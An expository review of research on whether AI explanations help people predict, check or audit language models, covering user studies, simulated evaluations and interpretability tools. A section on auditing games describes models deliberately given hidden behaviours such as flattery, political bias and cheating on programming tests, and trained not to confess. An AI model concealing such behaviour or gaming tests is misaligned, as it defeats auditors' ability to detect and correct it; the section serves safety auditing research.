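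A study that includes only correct advice can't detect the harm from explanations of wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation and acknowledges it. Average accuracy can also hide harm because it counts all errors equally, even though a missed cancer or fraud is far worse than a false alarm.

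## Do a language model's explanations help people predict it?

In the most detailed test with human participants, a language model's explanations improved people's predictions of its answers by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance, but made people much more confident. When people have to judge whether an answer is right, explanations tend to make them more likely to accept it. That helps when the answer is correct, but it can make wrong answers harder to catch.

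### Reasons that sound right

A language model can explain an answer by writing out its reasoning step by step before giving it, which is often called chain of thought. It can also answer first and then write a justification, called a post-hoc explanation.

Either kind of explanation can be plausible (it makes sense to a reader) without being faithful (true to what drove the answer). The model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else, by producing likely text one piece at a time. It has learned from human writing what a good reason looks like, but it doesn't read the reason off a record of its own calculations. Even with step-by-step reasoning, which the model can use when it answers, the answer may also depend on things the text leaves out.

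In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout of its solutions to maths problems persuaded some of them. One of the better-informed participants disagreed, saying that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

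An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do next. Researchers can test whether it does without knowing how the model works inside.

### Bacon in Casablanca

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual test. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model would answer a related question. Because the second question is new, the person can't simply copy the answer from the explanation.

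In one example, GPT-4 gave a sensible explanation that was misleading about how it would behave. It answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

For each explanation, the researchers had language models write several related questions. Human annotators then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use common sense, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. The researchers discarded questions to which the explanation implied no answer and calculated two scores from the rest:

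precision = questions the model answered as the reader expected ÷ questions that remained

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

Suppose a model writes ten questions, the explanation implies an answer to six, and the model answers five of those six as expected. Precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Generality is higher if the six questions differ widely. For example, a claim that humans don't eat meat applies to more varied questions than a claim that Muslims don't eat pork. The two scores were almost unrelated, so explanations that applied to more varied questions were about as likely as narrower ones to predict the model's answers correctly.

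On yes-or-no trivia questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50%. Step-by-step reasoning was no more precise than after-the-fact explanations. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may do little to make it more predictable.

These scores don't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the answers without an explanation. Precision also leaves out the discarded questions, which made up about four in ten of the trivia questions.

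### Seven ways to change a question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They took 50 trivia questions that GPT-4 had answered yes or no, and changed each one in seven ways. Three of the changed versions came from language models that had to write a follow-up question. The other four came from specific edits:

- *Reversing an assumption* adds a condition meant to change the answer, such as asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea if the sea were 4,000 meters higher.
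- *Adding facts* puts relevant background into the question.
- *Replacing a word* substitutes a synonym or a broader term for the main one.
- *Changing the strength* turns "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", for example.

The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the changed question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason. In the second phase, they did the same, but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Half the explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and half were written after the answer.

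| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adding facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a word | 76% | 80% |
| Changing the strength | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

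Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions is too strong. The overall gain was about 15 more correct answers out of 700, or about two percentage points, and by a rough calculation the margin of error is about five points either way. Each row covers only 100 questions, so the differences between the rows' gains could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

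The differences in difficulty between kinds of edit are much clearer. Participants did well on the last three kinds, where they could often assume that GPT-4 would give the same answer, so an explanation had less room to help. On reversed assumptions they did worse than a coin toss, probably because they had a consistent but mistaken idea of how GPT-4 would respond.

One of these questions shows why an explanation might not help. The original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 said no. The changed question was whether they could if someone altered them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

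GPT-4 had explained that pins have set dimensions and weights, that Oscars are metal awards with a different purpose, and that using them would probably damage them and disrupt the game. The new condition removes the objections about size, shape and weight but leaves those about purpose and damage. A participant would predict yes if they thought the dimensions mattered most, but no if they thought the purpose did. GPT-4 hadn't indicated which of its reasons would be enough on its own.

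Participants did better when an explanation gave a rule they could apply directly. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would say few students were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations distracted people with a detail irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer, and some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

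### Why the AI judges seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth also gave a larger set of questions to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's score by about 31 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, far more than the two points for people.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, but the judges could decline to answer, and a declined question counted as wrong. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the stronger judge's average score rose from 54 to 70%. It attempted 64% of the questions without an explanation and 81% with one, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 86%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 72 to 79%, a gain of seven points instead of 16.

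The judges also often made different predictions from the participants. If both had guessed at random, they would have agreed about half the time. The weaker judge agreed with the participants on 60% of the questions without explanations and 59% with explanations. For the stronger judge, the published figures average 57% in both phases.

Explanations also helped people and the stronger judge most on different kinds of questions. People's largest gain was six points, on questions with added facts. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the judge gained one point on those questions and 23 on questions that changed the strength of a claim, where people gained two. A researcher who used only the judge could easily choose the wrong questions for a study with people.

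### How far the prediction results reach

The human result comes from one model, GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. A newer model's answers might match its stated reasons more consistently, which would make its explanations more useful for prediction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's explanations were about five points more precise than GPT-3.5's on the trivia questions, but two models are too few to show whether this trend continues.

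As in Hase and Bansal's tests, everyone first answered without explanations, so practice could account for some of the small gain in accuracy. Seeing the same questions again could also have raised confidence.

The instructions may have made the explanations less helpful. According to the written guide, participants would see the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question". But in the Oscars example, the reasoning is about the original question and ends with the answer to that question, "no". Participants who took the guide literally might have copied that answer for the follow-up.

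Short trivia questions with yes-or-no answers are also unlike most conversations with a chatbot, where people ask open questions and follow-ups. Chen and colleagues point out that a summary, for example, has many acceptable versions, so a person could understand a model well and still not predict its wording. They suggest asking people to pick the model's real output from a set of fakes.

People who use a chatbot need to know whether to believe the answer it gave them, and few need to predict its next one.

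### Catching a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and a made-up AI called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were right. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science and maths but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Five groups of 25 people each saw different information with the answers.

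The table shows how often people made the correct decision.

| Study and what people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Kim and colleagues* | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| *Palod and colleagues* | | |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| With full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |
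| With summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| With after-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so fake or irrelevant links might not have the same benefit. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, which is why so few people caught Theta's mistakes.

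Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30% of the time when an explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. This suggests that some people read closely enough to notice, but people still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time. With only three such questions, the difference may also be due to those questions being easier.

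In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These results are more favorable to full reasoning than the researchers' conclusion, which is that it persuades people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion fits the after-the-fact explanations better, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

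Showing arguments for and against gave the best results on wrong answers, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgements. The seven-point advantage over showing the answer alone could be due to chance, since the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 14 points. A larger test would be worthwhile, especially because most companies show users a summary of the reasoning, which made little difference here.

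People's opinions were again a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them. They rated the after-the-fact explanations as helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in reasoning written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step text, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct examples. With a layout that gave a plan before the steps that carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

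Only 13 people chose the plan as their favourite, against 11 for the plain text, although Lim and colleagues stress this preference. The difference in how well people found errors is more convincing, but each participant checked only one example in each layout, and the errors were visible in the text. Someone who finds a planted arithmetic error may not notice a false premise that is fluently worded and used consistently.

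### Looking inside the model

A written explanation may not be a record of what the model did, so another option is to show people the model's internal workings. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a technical background examine those workings in large language models.

A language model processes text in many successive layers. PatchLens displays a grid with a row for each piece of the input and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word, or part of a word, closest to the model's internal state at that point. People can also change the state. They might enter one sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and a matching one about the Colosseum, each stopping just before the city's name, then drag a cell from the first grid onto the second. If the model's prediction for the second sentence changes from "Rome" to "Paris",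 the state they moved must have carried information that affects the output, which is a kind of evidence a written explanation can't provide.

The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal AI background to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an existing tool that teaches how language models are built. Everyone then took a 13-question multiple-choice quiz on how the models produce text. One question was about what a model's explanation of its own answer is. The correct choice was that it is newly generated text that sounds plausible but doesn't come from a record of the model's internal steps.

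PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.7. The result is inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.8 points in Transformer Explainer's favour to 0.3 in PatchLens's. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught. Nobody took the quiz beforehand or without using a tool, so the study can't show how much either tool taught.

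Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users also found the work slightly less demanding. Neither result means that they understood more, and their quiz scores provide no evidence that they did.

After the quiz, people rated how well they could explain each of the nine topics it covered. The average rating was 3.5 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.3 for Transformer Explainer, although the PatchLens group had answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. People therefore had some idea of how much they knew overall, but the study could not establish whether they knew which topics they had understood. Fifteen of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

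## Can AI models stand in for human participants?

AI models can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but they are a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person. Some interpretability tools are now meant for AI agents, language models that carry out a series of actions on their own. Testing those tools with AI agents measures the benefit to real users. In a large test on ordinary conversations, three such tools gave no measurable benefit.

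Recruiting and paying participants is slow and expensive, so most studies compare only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, observe that researchers often pick those methods because they are popular. A model can repeat a task thousands of times under many different conditions. Researchers use models in three ways:

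- *To test for information.* They train a model on the explanations to see whether these contain anything useful for the task.
- *To imitate a reader.* A language model reads an explanation and answers the questions that a participant would answer.
- *As the intended user.* An AI agent uses an interpretability tool to investigate another model, a job that agents increasingly do.

### Training a model on the explanations

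Chen and colleagues call their method SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. It has three steps:

1. Collect examples that pair everything a participant would see with the correct answer. In a forward simulation task, each example has an input and its explanation, and the answer is the output of the model being explained.
2. Train a new model to give the answer from that information.
3. Test the new model on fresh examples.

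The researcher repeats this for each kind of explanation and once without any. If the new model is much more accurate with one kind, those explanations contain information relevant to the task. The new model is not designed to imitate human thinking, unlike the computer participant in *Rules or Weights?*.

Chen and colleagues compared SimEvals with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's human results. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition. Participants in one task judged whether raising a feature would raise a model's output. Those in the other tried to detect the false ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted in census data.

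| Task | Information shown | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the fault in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
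| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(The trained models' figures come from the largest amount of data tested.)

On the two tasks with new participants, the trained model's results matched people's on large differences between explanations but not on small ones. People beat guessing only with the explanations that had made the trained model almost perfect. When predicting the effect of raising a feature, the trained model did slightly better with SHAP or GAM than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse with them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore small differences.

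The forward simulation results provide weaker support. The human figures there match Hase and Bansal's results for income records. Those results combine forward and counterfactual tests, and only LIME's gain was statistically significant.

SimEvals also can't predict how well people will do. With LIME, the trained model correctly predicted the effect of raising a feature 92.9% of the time after four examples. People averaged 69.4% after 15 practice questions, because many learned to use the explanation but others did not.

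A low SimEvals score is therefore a reason to drop an explanation, unless people could combine the explanation with knowledge that the trained model lacks. A high score shows only that the explanation contains the needed information. Lage and colleagues' lists of rules all contained the complete answer, so SimEvals could not have shown which lists would slow people down. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls replacing people with this method unrealistic because cognitive biases also affect people's decisions.

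### The fraud orders again

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* applied SimEvals to the retail orders the three fraud analysts had reviewed. For each type of explanation, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 orders and tested it on the 500 the analysts had judged with that type. The table shows regret, the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes.

| Information shown | Fraud model alone | Trained stand-in | Analysts |
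|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

(The fraud model used no explanations. Its results vary because each row covers different orders. The analysts' 9.2% was 8.9% in the original study, perhaps because the researchers processed the data differently.)

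No explanation significantly reduced regret for the stand-in or for the analysts. The researchers count this agreement as initial evidence for SimEvals, but it is weak evidence, because two tests that are too small to detect a moderate benefit will usually both show no significant benefit. On average, the stand-in did better with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, while the analysts did slightly worse. Both did worst with LIME, but the fraud model also did worst on the orders shown with LIME, so those orders were probably just harder.

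The stand-in also predicted analysts' decisions on individual orders no better than the fraud model's own score did. Chen and Talwalkar recommend SimEvals only for narrowing the choices before a user study.

SimEvals can also provide ideas for new designs. The researchers removed the order details, leaving only the score and the six features in the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2% against 7.1%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading only a good summary of an order, though nobody has tested this with analysts.

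### Language models as readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-expert readers. The same models had written explanations of weekly forecasts of a French household's electricity use. In the group's earlier work, explanations of this kind had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 on automated ratings of qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

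In five experiments, the models judged forecasts for 60 weeks. They always received the numbers behind the forecast, including SHAP values in most conditions, and sometimes a written explanation.

| Judge's task | Correct with numbers only | Correct with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
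| Predict how the forecast would change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the changes in the first four rows was statistically significant, but a gain of several points is still possible. The first two rows appear to describe the same task with the same information, yet accuracy with the written explanation differed by almost nine points between them. That difference is larger than the change in accuracy from explanations in any of the four rows.

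The clearest result is in the last row. The researchers made the forecasts misleading by altering past consumption figures so that the figures no longer suited the season. The written explanations described the altered figures as if they made sense, and with these explanations the judges caught half as many of the bad forecasts. They also called the good forecasts reliable slightly more often. Kim and colleagues' human participants likewise accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers came with explanations.

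Lukassen and colleagues also tried placebo explanations, which described a different week. They conclude that having text to read raises confidence, whatever its content. But average confidence rose only from 3.81 out of 5 without text to 3.90 with a placebo and 3.95 with a real explanation, and the placebo's increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

The study's 2,730 judgements come from only two models, so it is closer to an experiment with two participants than to one with thousands. Both models are well behind those available in late 2026. The most important difference between the models and the intended readers is that a language model can read SHAP values directly, while the written explanations are for people who struggle to interpret them. These readers might gain much more from the prose, or might trust it too readily. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the harm would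 be greater for people, but they did not test this with people.

Hong and Roth did test both, and their AI judges gained far more from explanations than people did and often made different predictions.

### Tools for AI auditors

Developers audit language models to find harmful tendencies before release, and they increasingly use AI agents to do it. Some of the agents' tools read activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. Three tools turn these numbers into something readable:

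- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used one on a model trained to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed the word.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks each activation into a few active features, each with a short description.
- A *natural-language autoencoder*, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, writes a free-form description of an activation.

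Researchers have mostly tested such tools in auditing games. They train a behaviour into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In an early game with human auditors, three of four teams found the behaviour. But a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again, so researchers began using AI agents as auditors.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent could chat with a model, use one extra tool and make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. Agents made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

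Agents that could only chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the milder training against confession. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, an activation oracle raised the number of successes in 16 attempts from 1 to 14. The tools made little difference when the researchers had planted the behaviour through example conversations, and slightly lowered success after the stronger training against confession. The best tool, with 58.0% success overall, had another language model write many varied openings for the model to continue, and did not use the model's activations.

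Agents also overlooked useful evidence, as people do. One model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the three tools on behaviour that models show without any special training. They first had to find such behaviour and establish what caused it:

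1. A model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About nine in ten of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An AI investigator reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this with 10 to 15 edits to test possible causes.
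4. An AI judge checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that produces random whole numbers. The code multiplies a random fraction by its first setting, rounds down and adds its second setting, so settings of 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The settings were named "max" and "min", which suggest limits. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers with those names and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

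The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out edits with results in between, which made claims less likely to be misclassified by chance. Renaming the settings changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the surrounding code changed it by about six, so a claim about that edit would be false.

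In this counterfactual simulation test, an AI predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times. They couldn't edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

Each predictor's score was the chance that it would rate a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma from the conversation alone. It scored 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder and 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder. Other predictors didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

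Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the tools work by varying the number of consultations, testing a second model, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. None of this produced a benefit. With so many claims and such consistent results, any average benefit to Opus on this task is probably small.

The predictors did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 10 to 16% of claims, mostly towards predicting no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

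In an earlier run, Gemma had to look up information about streamers on the video site Twitch, and it chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

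### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Training a model on a narrow subject can leave obvious traces in its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after such training. When a model had been trained on false facts about baking, the differences showed signs of cooking even on unrelated text. An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model.

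An auditor can therefore look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, such as the hidden word "tree". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for ordinary behaviour, where the cause is usually something in the prompt. For example, an auditor can see the names "max" and "min" in the prompt but may find it difficult to tell that they matter.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the way a habit is planted in a model affects how often it is identified. The researchers gave small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, and matched how often the habits appeared across the training methods. Given the same question and the same tool, activation oracles, an AI investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the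 time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

Planting is unlikely to fully explain Karvonen and colleagues' result, because the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the agent has to work out what the behaviour is, and even a vague clue can help. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors only had to judge a cause that someone had already suggested, and they could see the whole conversation. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Such an oracle could help an auditor who hasn't seen the text, but not a predictor who has.

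Karvonen and colleagues reply that auditors seldom need help thinking of causes. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause the autoencoder had suggested within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers accept that tools may still be useful for suggesting what is hidden in an unfamiliar model.

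The new test is also a proxy, as its designers acknowledge. Anyone who can make these predictions could edit the prompt and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool for this task. Auditors need tools for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a possible test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool which fails where researchers can check it deserves less trust where they can't. Baer and colleagues made a similar case for guessing tasks. The argument is reasonable as long as both kinds of question depend on similar information in the activations, but the activations may contain signs of a suspected test that the transcript leaves out.

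### Planted cues and broader questions

Research on written reasoning has a similar problem with planted cases. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would help another language model predict their answers to changed questions. In one version, they planted a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the predictor had to say what the model would answer without it. Training raised the score by 35 points in this version and by 2 points in a broader one, where a language model wrote varied related questions.

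These gains are on different scales. The broader test used ordinary accuracy, while the narrow one used

score = √(share of cue-driven answers identified × share of other answers correctly cleared)

A predictor that correctly identifies 90% of the cue-driven answers and 40% of the others scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. One that attributes every answer to the cue scores zero, even if it is often right. A low starting score can therefore rise a long way once the reasoning mentions the cue only when it affected the answer. The models learned to report cues that favored an answer, but the training didn't carry over to cues that counted against one.

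### Would people benefit?

Karvonen and colleagues' result applies directly to AI agents that audit other models, but it doesn't show whether the same tools would help a human auditor. A person might predict less well than Opus from a long conversation, so a tool might help them more. But a person might also trust a fluent description of an activation too much. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that one such tool could reconstruct activations nearly as well as others while 99.3% of its descriptions were implausible, so good technical scores don't guarantee that a tool's descriptions can be trusted.

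The choice of AI reader can also reverse a result. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five language models of varying ability. The explanations improved the weaker readers' predictions but worsened those of the stronger readers, which acted on specific statements that were often wrong. A researcher using a single AI reader could therefore have judged the explanations either useful or harmful, and would have needed to test people on the same claims to learn which result applied to human readers.

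## When must a laboratory result carry over to real use?

A laboratory result must carry over to real use when someone uses it to predict how an explanation will affect people outside the laboratory. This isn't necessary when the aim is to show that something can happen, or to refute a general claim about how people understand models. Developers usually claim that their explanations will help users, so they need results that carry over.

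### Explanations as a means to better decisions

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that an explanation's value is how much it improves a stated decision. They criticise researchers for judging explanations by faithfulness to the model, users' ratings or users' ability to predict the model's output, without saying what people would use the explanations for.

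In their method, researchers first list the possible actions and the unknown facts that matter, and estimate how likely each fact is. They then give every combination of action and fact a score. This lets them calculate the most that anyone could gain from the information about individual cases:

potential gain = best average score when using the information about each case − best average score when treating every case alike

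Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5, because nobody then finds out whether the patient has the disease.

Suppose 35 of 100 patients have the disease. Doing a biopsy on everyone would score 0.35 on average and doing none would score 0.50, so the best uniform policy is to do none. Now suppose X-rays look suspicious for 40 patients, 32 of whom have the disease, and clear for the other 60. A doctor who made perfect use of the X-rays would do a biopsy on the 40 and score (32 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 100, or 0.62, so the potential gain over doing none is 0.12. The table adds invented results for real doctors.

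| Who decides | Biopsies | Ill patients among them | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets a biopsy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors with the model's prediction | 40 | 25 | 0.55 |
| Doctors with the prediction and an explanation | 40 | 29 | 0.59 |
| Perfect use of the X-rays | 40 | 32 | 0.62 |

Without the explanation, the doctors already achieve 0.05 of the possible 0.12, so an explanation can add at most 0.07. The explanation adds 0.04, a little over half of that maximum, and the gain would be hard to judge without this comparison.

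The potential gain describes the decision, and its formula doesn't include the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before they design any explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is calculated from the input and the prediction, and the ideal decision-maker has already used all the information in both. An explanation can help only people who would otherwise miss some of that information.

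The potential gain also depends heavily on the scores. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.8 instead of 0.5, biopsying the suspicious group would do no better than leaving them alone, so the potential gain would be zero even with the same patients and X-rays.

### Making sense of a null result

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have been poor, or there may have been nothing to gain. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies to separate these possibilities. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and without help their judgements achieved about a fifth of the potential gain. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations held almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed, and they changed accuracy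 by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, though they applied it after the results were known.

In the hotel study, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. So even a real improvement in decisions doesn't show that the explanation's content caused it. A developer who wants to build a better explanation needs a more controlled comparison to find the cause.

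These estimates should be treated with caution. Guo and colleagues also used real hospital records to estimate a potential gain of 0.12 for biopsies, about a quarter of the score without any information. But they chose the 0.5 for demonstration, and inferred the doctors' decisions by applying rules to written X-ray reports. They also had to sort the X-rays into groups, because a program that treated each image as unique could memorise the answers. A doctor who noticed a detail lost in the grouping could score above the estimated maximum.

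Some uses of explanations don't fit the method well. Readers raised two in response to Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper. One pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a model that gives no reasons, so explanations could be worth having even if they made decisions slightly worse. Another argued that people subject to an algorithm's decision may be owed an explanation out of respect. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the scores leave out something people value, but doubted that most research on explanations concerned such cases.

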